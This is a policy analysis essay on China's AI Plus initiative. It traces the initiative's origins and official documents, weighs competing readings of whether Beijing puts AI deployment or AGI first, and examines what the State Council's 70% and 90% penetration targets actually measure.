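# China's AI Plus Initiative: Does It Show an Application-First Strategy?

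## What AI Plus is and why its meaning is disputed

AI Plus, also written AI+, is the Chinese government's programme for using artificial intelligence across the economy, public services and government offices. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, the government published its goals and tasks in August 2025, and in March 2026 the national legislature approved a five-year plan that continues it to 2030. The "plus" links AI to a particular field, as in AI plus manufacturing, healthcare or energy. In the programme's main policy document, the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. These include crop breeding, medical diagnosis, tenders for public contracts and research methods in philosophy.

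Outside analysts argue about AI Plus's emphasis. Several of the best-known American AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The 2025 AI Plus document is instead about diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use by firms, offices and households. Matt Sheehan points out in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the document does not present AGI as the source of the promised changes and gives little space to developing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time.

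Diffusion and frontier research use some of the same resources. The scarcest is compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. A chip being used to analyse hospital scans is unavailable for training a frontier model, so analysts look to a programme like AI Plus for signs of how Beijing ranks diffusion and frontier research.

### The institutions and their documents

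China's Communist Party hierarchy stands above its government hierarchy. The Politburo, which has twenty-odd members, is at the top of the Party, and seven of them form its Standing Committee under Xi Jinping. The State Council runs the government, and its head, Li Qiang, also sits on the Standing Committee.

Two of the agencies under the State Council matter most for AI Plus. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. It descends from a Soviet-style planning commission and took its present name in 2003, when it gave up some of the stricter forms of planning (Harris 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry. According to Sheehan, the NDRC wrote the August 2025 document, although the State Council issued it, and had by then spent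 about two years steering AI policy across the bureaucracy. Economic planners would tend to write about sectors and growth regardless of what other parts of the state were doing about frontier AI.

AI Plus has appeared in several kinds of official document, which carry different weight. The government work report is the premier's annual address to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), which meets each March. It reviews the past year and sets tasks for the coming one. Li (2024), in *Report on the Work of the Government*, set targets of around 5 percent growth and over 12 million new urban jobs, gave the main budget totals, and covered a long list of policy areas, many in a sentence or two. Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2024) records that the deputies adopted the report six days after he delivered it. A phrase in the report has the premier's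 backing for the year but comes with almost no instruction.

A State Council "opinion" is guidance from the cabinet to the bodies beneath it, not a law. The August 2025 document, usually known in English as the AI Plus Opinions, is addressed to the provincial governments and to all the ministries and commissions. When the State Council wants binding rules, it can issue administrative regulations or propose legislation to the NPC's standing committee. Li told the NPC that in 2023 the State Council had formulated or revised 25 sets of regulations and sent the committee ten legislative proposals. Officials have to act on an opinion because it comes from their superiors, but they have a good deal of freedom in how they do so. In this case, the State Council asks each region and department to fit the work to local conditions.

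The five-year plan ranks above both. Its preface, in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes it as a statement of the state's strategic intentions and the government's priorities, and as a guide for the conduct of "social actors" generally. Its preparation is correspondingly long. Harris traces the current plan from a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024, through nine months of consultation under Xi in 2025, to the Central Committee's formal recommendations that October and the NPC's approval on 12 March 2026. Although the plan is nominally a government document, the Party drove its preparation.

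Even so, less of the plan is binding than a newcomer might expect. Harris counts only 20 numerical targets, of which only eight are binding. In 2006 the planners changed the word for "plan" in the title from *jihua* to *guihua*, which has a looser sense of strategic guidance. Under the closing chapter, on implementation, the state assigns particular bodies responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in public services, environmental protection and security. For industrial development, the state promises only a favourable policy, institutional and legal environment. Much of AI Plus seems to fall under industrial development, so even within the plan it probably relies more on incentives than on orders.

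### Call and response

A Chinese technology policy such as AI Plus works, in Sheehan's phrase, as a "call-and-response". The leadership sets a grand goal and lists many things to promote and encourage. Ministries and local officials take this to mean that the technology is a priority and that their superiors will reward almost any effort to advance it with better performance marks and quicker promotion. Companies and investors then follow the subsidies and preferential treatment. American legislation, by contrast, typically specifies who must do what, on whose authority and with how much money. Sheehan compares the Chinese documents to American executive orders, but says they are vaguer and reach further, influencing even university presidents and parents deciding what their children should study.

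His examples are projects that followed an earlier policy, the 2017 national AI plan. A district branch of the Beijing police paid 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) for software that tracks people through security cameras. An engineering university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. A development zone in Nanjing announced an AI venture fund of 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) and research subsidies of 5 million yuan for each firm that set up there. Sheehan says many such projects are plainly wasteful when judged individually, and the case for the method rests on their combined effect.

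Within weeks of the Opinions, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued an "AI+Energy" policy, in which Sheehan counted 33 mentions of data. A manufacturing policy followed. The *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out plans to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and nurture two or three firms capable of dominating an industrial ecosystem worldwide. The *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), also translated by CSET, opens by saying that it was written to meet the requirements of the State Council's Opinions.

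The Opinions differ most sharply from a statute on funding. In them, the State Council asks for stronger fiscal support and for "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait for its returns, but it sets aside no money. The five-year plan goes somewhat further by promising that central funds will prioritize its major tasks and projects, though the amounts still depend on annual budgets. Those who carry out the initiative must therefore find most of the money elsewhere, and Sheehan doubts that local governments now have it.

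The policy can have effects without much spending, though. Sheehan writes of "policy as permission", meaning that an official who tries out an AI system and fails has some political cover because the State Council asked for experiments. He also thinks the Opinions' line about data and copyright rules suited to AI development may nudge judges towards letting companies train models on copyrighted work, at no cost to the treasury. So the absence of a budget does not show that the leadership is indifferent, but the text alone does not show how much Beijing is prepared to spend.

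### From Internet Plus to the five-year plan

The "Plus" formula predates AI Plus. In 2015 the government launched Internet Plus, a policy for connecting traditional businesses to online platforms. Artificial intelligence was only the eleventh item in it, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Internet Plus connected restaurants with diners and delivery riders, but it didn't change the food. The experts the newsletter cites expect AI Plus to go further and change how firms organise production and make decisions. The government released the State Council's national AI plan, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, on 20 July 2017. Sheehan still considers it more important than the AI Plus Opinions.

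AI Plus entered official language on 5 March 2024, when Li Qiang delivered that year's work report. In the English text that China Daily (2024) published, the promise to "launch an AI Plus initiative" is only one clause in a sentence about the digital economy, between research on big data and the building of industry clusters. Li did not define the initiative. South China Morning Post's *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth*, an opinion article published after the Opinions came out, describes the initiative at this stage as a broad slogan, which seems fair.

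Some accounts mistakenly place the launch nine months later, at the Central Economic Work Conference of 11 and 12 December 2024, the annual meeting where the leadership sets economic priorities for the coming year. The mistake is easy to make because the official summary, in China Daily's *China holds Central Economic Work Conference to make plans for 2025* (2024), repeats the March report's wording, including the verb "launch". CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's international arm, reported that "AI+" was one of two new phrases in the conference's task for science and technology. Jia's *Full text & Analysis of the Central Economic Work Conference* counted it among seven action plans and special initiatives that the conference had introduced.

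The phrase was new to the December conference's summary, but Premier Li had already used it in his March 2024 work report. In a note on the conference, DG Trésor, the French treasury, correctly described AI+ as an initiative that the government had announced at the "two sessions", the yearly gathering of the NPC and its advisory counterpart. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) also traces it to the 2024 work report. The December conference gave the phrase greater political weight because the Party's whole top leadership now publicly endorsed it.

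In the March 2025 work report, Li promised to "continue" the initiative, a word that fits badly with a launch only three months earlier. According to the passage in China Daily's *“人工智能+”行动 AI Plus initiative* (2025), the government would support wide use of large AI models and develop connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, intelligent robots and smart manufacturing equipment. The State Council's Opinions, dated 21 August 2025 and released on 26 August, set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 and put the NDRC in charge of coordination.

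In October 2025, the Central Committee included AI Plus in its recommendations for the next five-year plan. In the work report he submitted on 5 March 2026, Li promised to "advance and expand" AI Plus, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The NPC received the draft plan the same day. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the draft raised the initiative to a top national priority. In the version that the NPC approved a week later, AI Plus, which had been a single clause two years earlier, opens a chapter on applying digital technology and has a separate box with an entry for each of the six fields.

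### What the argument is about

AI Plus has clearly risen in rank, but analysts disagree about why. Sheehan argues that applications are probably the leadership's first priority, because the programme is likely to be the Party's largest push in the coming years to mobilise scarce money, chips, talent and bureaucratic energy for AI, and the leadership has directed that push at applications. He acknowledges that the talk of applications could be meant to hide a focus on AGI, a possibility that the analyst Julian Gewirtz has raised. The opinion article in the South China Morning Post says that the Opinions stop short of pursuing AGI, but that their provisions on basic AI capabilities show an ambition well beyond immediate uses. Others think that Beijing is pursuing deployment and AGI together, or that it would prioritise frontier AI if it had the chips.

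The initiative's audience makes its meaning harder to judge. County officials and factory managers can buy and install AI systems but cannot train frontier models, so a call addressed to them will be mostly about use, whatever the government privately believes about AGI. A government that believes in AGI could also expect a great deal from it in twenty years but very little in five. The question is whether a programme built around use can show what Beijing expects from AGI, and when.

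## How a policy can reveal what a government expects

A policy is evidence of what a government expects only if the government would have chosen differently had it expected something else. If Beijing would have launched AI Plus whatever it thought of AGI, outsiders can't infer its view of AGI from the launch, however large the programme is. It is therefore useful to work out what Beijing would probably write, say, buy and build under each of the views that analysts attribute to it.

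### Ranking, timing and desire

People who ask whether China is serious about AGI may be asking any of three things: what Beijing puts first when deployment and frontier research compete for chips and money, when it thinks AGI will arrive, or whether it wants AGI at all. Answering one does not settle the others, since a government could expect AGI within five years and still dread it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority and that most of the country's influential policy advisers do not believe it is imminent. They add that it is unclear whether the leaders see AGI as a desirable goal. The view about timing is the advisers', and the leaders may not share it.

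The usual slang term, "AGI-pilled," obscures these differences. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, staged a debate in early 2025 on whether China was racing to AGI. It defined "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI able to surpass people at essentially all cognitive tasks is likely within years, and said that this belief justifies large-scale investment. Because this definition combines a forecast with a spending decision, it doesn't fit a government that accepts the forecast but declines to spend. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab prefers a milder term, describing Beijing as "AGI-curious" because it wants to explore the idea but has many nearer problems that it wants AI to solve.

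It also matters whom "China" refers to. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian tells readers to define both "China" and "AGI" before asking any expert how seriously China takes AGI. Several founders of Chinese AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. But the dispute over AI Plus is about the Party leadership and the State Council, so a founder's ambition is relevant only if the leadership shares or funds it.

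### Four readings of Beijing's priorities

Analysts' accounts of Beijing's priorities fall into four groups. The groups overlap unless we ask both what Beijing ranks first today and what it would rank first with ample chips and money.

- **Application-first:** Beijing ranks deployment above AGI and would still do so with all the chips it wanted, because it expects the payoff there.
- **Constraint:** Beijing ranks deployment above AGI for now, but would put the frontier first if it had the chips and money.
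- **Dual-track:** Beijing ranks neither above the other. It treats deployment and progress towards AGI as two main aims that support each other.
- **Concealment:** Beijing already ranks AGI first and uses public talk of applications to hide it.

A leadership can fit at most one of these four rankings at a time, and one that is still undecided fits none. Any of the four could go with AGI in three years or in thirty.

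The application-first reading has the most supporters. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, argues that Chinese policymakers see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than a break in human history. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* suggests to American readers that the Chinese state sincerely believes in its judgment about where AI will bring benefits. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, whose working paper is the subject of HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, call China's strategy "diffusion-forward" and think Beijing is betting that AI will matter most inside the factories and supply chains where China already has scale. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds a political motive: officials want widespread use that they can monitor and steer. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI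 Race* names other well-known Americans with similar views, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, writing with Selina Xu, and Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations.

Much of this writing describes what Beijing does without considering what it would do with more chips. A shortage of chips could also explain why China prioritises near-term applications. The American Affairs article is more careful, because it considers both the suspicion that China is settling for less than the frontier and the possibility that Beijing sincerely judges applications to be the better strategy. Even so, it concludes that the central government has not yet decided on a single approach.

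The fullest case for the dual-track reading is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which rejects the label "application-first". It argues that deployment brings in revenue and keeps the Party legitimate, while frontier research gives China advanced models that no foreign government can take away. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a local version, in which state-backed bodies are putting AI into the city's businesses and daily life, partly so that the AI can learn from the experience and develop into AGI.

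Few analysts attribute China's approach to constraints alone. In ChinaTalk's debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, the Believer blames export controls for China's lack of very large computing clusters: "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters." The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, underused sites, so the problem must be a lack of conviction. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's approach partly to necessity and partly to policy.

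Qian's account makes it harder to distinguish constraint from choice. She suggests that a shortage of compute gave Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories of AGI in which compute is not decisive, and that the shortage, the official emphasis on deployment and real conviction probably developed together. If the same happened to officials, they may by now sincerely prefer the approach that the shortage pushed them towards. A sudden supply of chips might then change their behaviour slowly or not at all, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the shortage had never mattered.

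Few people openly defend the concealment reading, which Gewirtz raised as a possibility. The online essay *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* goes further, proposing that a military command complex may hide a data centre for AGI. Its author concedes that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the site, but points out that a covert programme would try to hide it.

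### What each reading would lead one to expect

| | Application-first | Dual-track | Constraint | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy texts** | Targets for use; AGI absent or mentioned in passing | Goals for use and for AGI, with links between them | Targets for use; heavy stress on chips and self-reliance | Targets for use; little or nothing on AGI |
| **Speeches** | Leaders talk about growth and industry, in private as in public | Leaders call for breakthroughs and applications together | Leaders dwell on foreign chokepoints and talk more about the frontier as supply improves | Leaders are modest in public and urgent in private |
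| **Budgets** | Most money goes to adoption, even in good years | Large sums go to both | Frontier spending jumps whenever chips or money allow | Large sums go to projects that public accounts do not explain |
| **Chips** | Many users share them; Beijing is in no hurry to import | The state protects a large share for training | Beijing seeks every good chip it can get and gives training first call | Beijing stockpiles secretly and builds hidden clusters |
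| **Rollout** | Officials judge projects by output and savings | Deployments send data back to frontier labs | Small, cheap models spread widely | Rollout goes ahead but gives way to training when chips run short |

Policy texts are weak evidence for choosing between the readings. In three of the four columns, we would expect a plan full of adoption targets, and in the fourth, the authorities could put the AGI goals in another document. Public speeches can't reveal a hidden programme, because a leadership that is hiding one will say the same things as a leadership without one. Spending and chips are better evidence, because a government that misdirects them uses up real resources.

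Chan therefore proposes three tests. If Beijing were sprinting to AGI, he argues, it would have let companies import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, taken over data centres from firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and pushed developers to stop giving their models away. In February 2026 he saw none of this. That is good evidence against a sprint but weaker evidence against a slower pursuit, because a state that hoped to reach AGI on Chinese chips in the 2030s would also restrict imports to guarantee its own chipmakers some customers. Brookings explains the import limits as protection for the domestic chip industry.

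The test about open models may soon give a different result. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference, cites lab leaders as saying they had felt no government pressure to close their models. It also notes press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would show that Beijing thought the models valuable, but not why, since governments also restrict exports of battery technology.

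Deployment is the weakest evidence for choosing between the application-first and dual-track readings. Many of the Chinese scientists whom Qian surveys believe that AI will reach human-level intelligence only by acting in the physical world and learning from the results. On that theory, putting a robot in a car factory is both a way to raise productivity and a step towards AGI. Deployment would favour the dual-track reading only if there were evidence that the resulting data goes back to the labs that train frontier models, and that officials planned this.

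### Why priority says little about belief

Even if Beijing clearly put deployment first, that would not show that it doubts AGI, because a government that expects AGI soon may prefer to let someone else get there first. The leader in a new technology pays for the failed experiments. Once it succeeds, everyone else knows that the goal is reachable and roughly which method works, and can copy it for much less. In AI, one especially cheap way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large-scale attempts at this, though it attributes only part of the Chinese labs' progress to distillation.

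Prominent Chinese researchers talk like fast followers. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as saying that once someone has validated a technical path, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate it and in some areas do better, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker at the same meeting, Yang Qiang, compared AI to the internet, which started in America and which Chinese companies then turned into consumer products such as WeChat. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese labs expect to benefit even from American work on alignment (making powerful models do what people intend) and security (keeping them out of the wrong hands). These are the views of scientists and companies. Chan infers that similar confidence is widespread in China, but he cites no statement from the leadership to that effect.

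Following makes sense if letting others go first saves more than the benefits lost during the delay plus the loss from never catching up, multiplied by the chance of that happening. A government that is certain AGI is coming can still spend its money on hospitals and steelworks if the chance of never catching up is close to zero, but it ought to race if the chance is even a few percent and the loss would be enormous.

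A government's beliefs about what follows AGI may therefore matter more than when it expects AGI to arrive. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong contributor jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to fear reaching AGI second.

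Paying for frontier models also doesn't show that a government expects AGI, since one that thinks AGI is a fantasy may still fund them. Washington could cut off Chinese hospitals and factories if they depended on American models, and a better base model improves ordinary products whether or not it leads to AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic similarly argues that narrower economic or military aims could justify China's $47 billion semiconductor fund. Companies also have everyday reasons to build things that look like steps towards AGI. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, a Shanghai developer with a commercial reputation, which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. MiniMax did not mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, though an American lab might have presented the same figure as progress towards it.

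Fear of advanced AI also makes it harder to infer a government's expectations from its policy. On 27 November 2026, the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, on the practical challenges facing global AI governance. The article warns that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. This is evidence that its author takes very advanced AI seriously. But a government with this fear might race to control the technology, hold its own labs back, or seek an agreement with other countries. The article calls for international cooperation and does not address how Beijing should divide its chips.

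### Spreading a technology or inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known argument for putting deployment first on its merits. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity only as they spread through many industries, usually over decades, and that the country that spreads them best pulls ahead even if others made the discoveries. He is disputing the common view that a country rises by inventing the key technologies of its age and dominating the new industries they create.

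Ding's main evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in scientific fields such as chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry but failed to overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. Ding argues that the difference was how well each country trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt new technology to local uses.

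A similar idea has been available to Chinese readers for years. The American Affairs article traces it to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose 2018 book *AI Superpowers* predicted that after a breakthrough, an "army of tinkerers" would take over from a few elite researchers. Lee also thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. Ding's argument assumes only that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, however capable it becomes, so it does not depend on AGI being distant or impossible.

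Those who want the United States to race reject this assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes them, notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Supporters of such a programme argue that AGI could give whoever acquires it first a lasting lead. Once AI can do AI research, it helps build a better model, which does the research faster, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. Ding's cases would then be a poor guide, because technologies like the steam engine could not design their own successors. The threat might also be military. Sheehan told Thompson that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities.

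In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, replies that the race has no finish line. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its export controls. When good models are cheap and plentiful, he argues, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them best. He adds that a model's security accreditation for American military use can take over a year, so an army with a better model may not be able to use it promptly. Sheehan reports that nuclear security specialists have trouble accepting the idea of a decisive advantage.

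Graylin's evidence that the gap is shrinking is not a strong reply by itself. The claim is that catching up will become impossible once AI improves itself, and on that view this process had barely begun in the period his figures cover. His point about deployment is better, because a laboratory result has to pass through testing, factories and trained staff before it adds to national power. This is Ding's mechanism, and it seems sound for steel or medicine. It is less reassuring for cyberattacks, where software can do damage without a factory. And if AGI could do an engineer's work, whoever had it first might overcome the shortage of skilled people that slowed earlier technologies.

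Ding's theory therefore gives Beijing a defensible reason to put applications first, but only if a latecomer can still catch up. This does not show that Beijing accepts the theory, or that China would be good at following it. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, and CSIS finds it unclear whether China has any advantage over the United States in spreading AI. A government that knew of such a weakness might well launch a programme like AI Plus to correct it, whatever it thought about AGI.

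### An illustration with numbers

Bayes' rule calculates how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. One starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 100%. The numbers here are invented to show how the reasoning works.

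Suppose each of the four readings starts at 25%, and the evidence is a national plan for spreading AI that does not name AGI, like the AI Plus Opinions. An application-first government would very probably write such a plan, so we give that a chance of 0.9. A dual-track government might have wanted AGI in the text but could have left it to another document, so its chance is 0.6. The constraint and concealment readings get 0.8 each. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and each reading's updated probability is its chance divided by the sum of all four, 3.1. For the application-first reading, 0.9 divided by 3.1 is about 29%.

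Another piece of evidence is a brief official call to explore AGI, such as the phrase in the 2026 five-year plan. One would expect this from a dual-track government (0.7). It would be fairly natural for a constrained one (0.5), less so for an application-first one (0.3), and odd for a government trying to hide its interest in AGI (0.2).

| Reading | Start | Chance of the plan | After the plan | Chance of the AGI call | After both |
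|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-first | 25% | 0.9 | 29% | 0.3 | 22% |
| Dual-track | 25% | 0.6 | 19% | 0.7 | 34% |
| Constraint | 25% | 0.8 | 26% | 0.5 | 32% |
| Concealment | 25% | 0.8 | 26% | 0.2 | 13% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The plan alone changes the probability of any reading by at most six points. A single phrase then changes the probability of the dual-track reading by 15 points, because the chance of seeing the phrase differs much more between readings than the chance of seeing the plan.

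Multiplying the two sets of chances assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each reading, meaning that if we knew which reading was true, the wording of the first document would not help us guess the wording of the second. This assumption is doubtful here. A dual-track government might leave AGI out of its deployment plan because it meant to put it in the five-year plan. The chance of the AGI call, given the earlier omission, might then be 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the final probability of the dual-track reading would be 39%.

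The results also depend on how one translates the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Chan thinks Chinese officials generally seem to mean general-purpose AI when they use it, but Qian thinks this interpretation no longer works for the five-year plan. Someone who sided with Chan might say that an application-first government could easily have included the phrase, and raise the probability of that from 0.3 to 0.6. If every other number in the table stays the same, the application-first reading moves into first place at 36%, ahead of dual-track at 28%, constraint at 26% and concealment at 11%.

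An observer would need evidence nine times as likely under one reading as under the others to raise that reading's probability from 25% to 75%. The AI Plus plan is at most one and a half times as likely under one reading as under another. A state takeover of private data centres for a single training project might well be nine times as likely under one reading as under the others, which is why Chan watches for it.

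The same arithmetic applies when a search for a secret AGI cluster finds nothing. Suppose the chance of that result is 0.7 if Beijing is hiding a cluster, since it would hide it well, and 0.99 under each of the other readings. If the concealment reading starts at a probability of 25%, an empty search lowers it to about 19%. Better hiding would make the drop smaller, but an empty search still wouldn't make concealment more likely.

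## What the 2025 State Council document says

The AI Plus Opinions are mainly a plan for spreading AI, but a few sentences concern basic theory, chips and very large computing clusters, so people who disagree about Beijing's priorities can cite the same document. CSET's English translation is only ten pages long. The Chinese original is clearer than the translation on several points, including what the best-known targets refer to.

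### Goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035

The State Council wants China to integrate AI broadly and deeply into the six fields by 2027, and the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70%. By then, it also wants the core industries of the "intelligent economy" to be growing fast, AI to play a much larger part in public governance, and China's system for open cooperation on AI to have improved. By 2030, it wants the penetration rate to exceed 90% and the intelligent economy to be a major source of growth. For 2035, it promises only that China will have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, in support of the Party's older goal of basically achieving "socialist modernization" by that year.

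The penetration rate is the only goal with a number. None of the goals is a capability that AI models should reach by a given date. A government that treated AGI as a scheduled national project might set such a milestone, though it would also have good reason not to publish one it could miss.

### The six fields and the eight supporting tasks

In Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025), an NDRC official explained why the government needed the document. The official said that AI was moving from experiments to creating value, but that people disagreed about its role, supply did not match demand, and "last-mile" obstacles kept getting in the way of real use. These problems concern diffusion, and the official did not complain, at least in this account, that Chinese models were too weak.

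The measures in the six fields are likewise practical, and there are many of them. In science and technology, the State Council asks for large AI models for scientific work, open datasets to go with them, and joint research linking AI with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. In industry, it wants factories to use AI at every stage from design and pilot testing to production and service, and farmers to have more drones and robots. It also wants "AI-native" companies, which build their whole business around AI instead of adding it to an existing one. For consumers, it promotes AI phones, connected cars and companionship apps, and it suggests combining AI with brain-computer interfaces and low-altitude flight.

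The document's plans for people's livelihoods include AI teachers and study partners, a health assistant for every resident, and agents for jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In governance, officials are to use AI for disaster warning, policing, controlling online information, and monitoring air, water and soil. In global cooperation, the field least like the others, the State Council promises to make AI technology available as open source, help developing countries build their own capabilities, and support the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

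In one sentence on jobs, the State Council asks officials to assess the risks that AI poses to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that create work. Sheehan knows of no higher-level Chinese document that addresses AI unemployment directly. He links the sentence to growing official concern and mentions taxi drivers in Wuhan who protested against robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. The planners evidently expect AI to do a fair amount of paid human work, which is well short of expecting AGI.

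The eight supporting tasks cover models, data, computing power, the environment for applications, open-source software, talent, policy and law, and security. Most are about making AI easier to adopt:

- Data suppliers should receive compensation or a share of revenue according to the value that their data contributes.
- The government should set up national "pilot bases" for trying out AI applications, and tolerate trials that fail.
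- Universities should count open-source contributions towards students' credits and the assessment of staff.
- Companies should use shares and stock options to attract and keep skilled people.
- Public bodies should use their purchasing to support AI.
- Developers and regulators should guard against hallucinations, biased algorithms and models whose workings nobody can explain.

The State Council puts all eight tasks under a heading about basic support capabilities. At least in the document's layout, better models and chips support the six fields. According to Economic Information Daily's summary, the needs of industry guide the policy, and foundational work advances alongside them.

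### What the 70% and 90% refer to

In Chinese, both targets concern the *pujilü*, or penetration rate, of "applications such as" new-generation smart terminals and agents. CSET's translation leaves out "applications such as", which makes an open-ended list look complete. It also translates *pujilü* as "penetration rate" for 2027 but "adoption rate" for 2030, so English readers might think the State Council meant to measure two different things. Smart terminals are devices with AI in them. The State Council's examples are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables.

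The State Council does not say what the rates are percentages of. They could be percentages of the population, households, firms, government offices or all the devices in use. Sheehan could not tell whether the rates apply to the six fields or to the whole economy. He asked several people, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, and their answers varied. Most added that the text isn't clear. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, also notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration. Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet that Jeffrey Ding translated, takes 90% to mean nearly every industry, every organisation and most individual users. That interpretation is possible, but the State Council does not state it.

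The rate can vary widely depending on what officials count. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 700 of whom carry an AI phone, and 100 firms, 15 of which use an agent. The rate is 70% if officials count people and 15% if they count firms. It might be 30% if they count only adults who use both a smart device and an agent, and 95% if they count only phones sold this year.

Chinese officials have defined such rates elsewhere. An official table of targets for 5G mobile networks, *5G 应用发展主要指标* ("main indicators for the development of 5G applications"), gives a formula for each. The *pujilü* among individuals is the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population, with a target of 40%. The rate for industry is called *shentoulü* and is the share of large industrial firms, as classified by the National Bureau of Statistics, that use 5G in their operations, with a target of 35%. The State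 Council used *pujilü*, the table's word for use by individuals, in AI Plus. This is a small reason to think that the drafters had individual users in mind, but the word is too common to settle the matter.

Local governments have since had to work with the target. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (Chongqing Municipal Government, 2026), the city's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, issued on 31 July 2026, lists 13 indicators and gives current figures for nine of them, including 392 AI companies and 85 high-quality datasets. For the penetration rate, it repeats the national target of 90% by 2030 but has only a dash in the column for 2025, so the city apparently still had no baseline figure eleven months after the Opinions came out. It promises to set up a system for monitoring key AI indicators in line with national arrangements. The plan also classes the penetration rate as an expectation, not a binding target.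 Its only two binding indicators limit illegal information in training data to 5% and require a pass rate of at least 90% for what models generate.

The targets became better known in English through a looser version, the headline of a Carnegie Endowment commentary published a week after the Opinions came out, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025). The State Council's 90% is a rate of use for devices, agents and similar applications, not a share of the economy's output, firms or jobs. A worker with an AI phone may count towards the target even if her factory operates as it did before. Integrating AI broadly and deeply into the six fields is a separate goal with no percentage attached.

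In the body of the article, Singer writes more carefully of deploying applications across 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy, but the Chinese text does not define the 90% as a share of the economy or any part of it. His hospital example shows why the difference matters. He argues that a hospital cannot simply install ChatGPT, because it needs months or years of development to fit AI to its medical work, legal duties and existing systems. Buying smart devices for the staff would take far less time and might raise the penetration rate as much.

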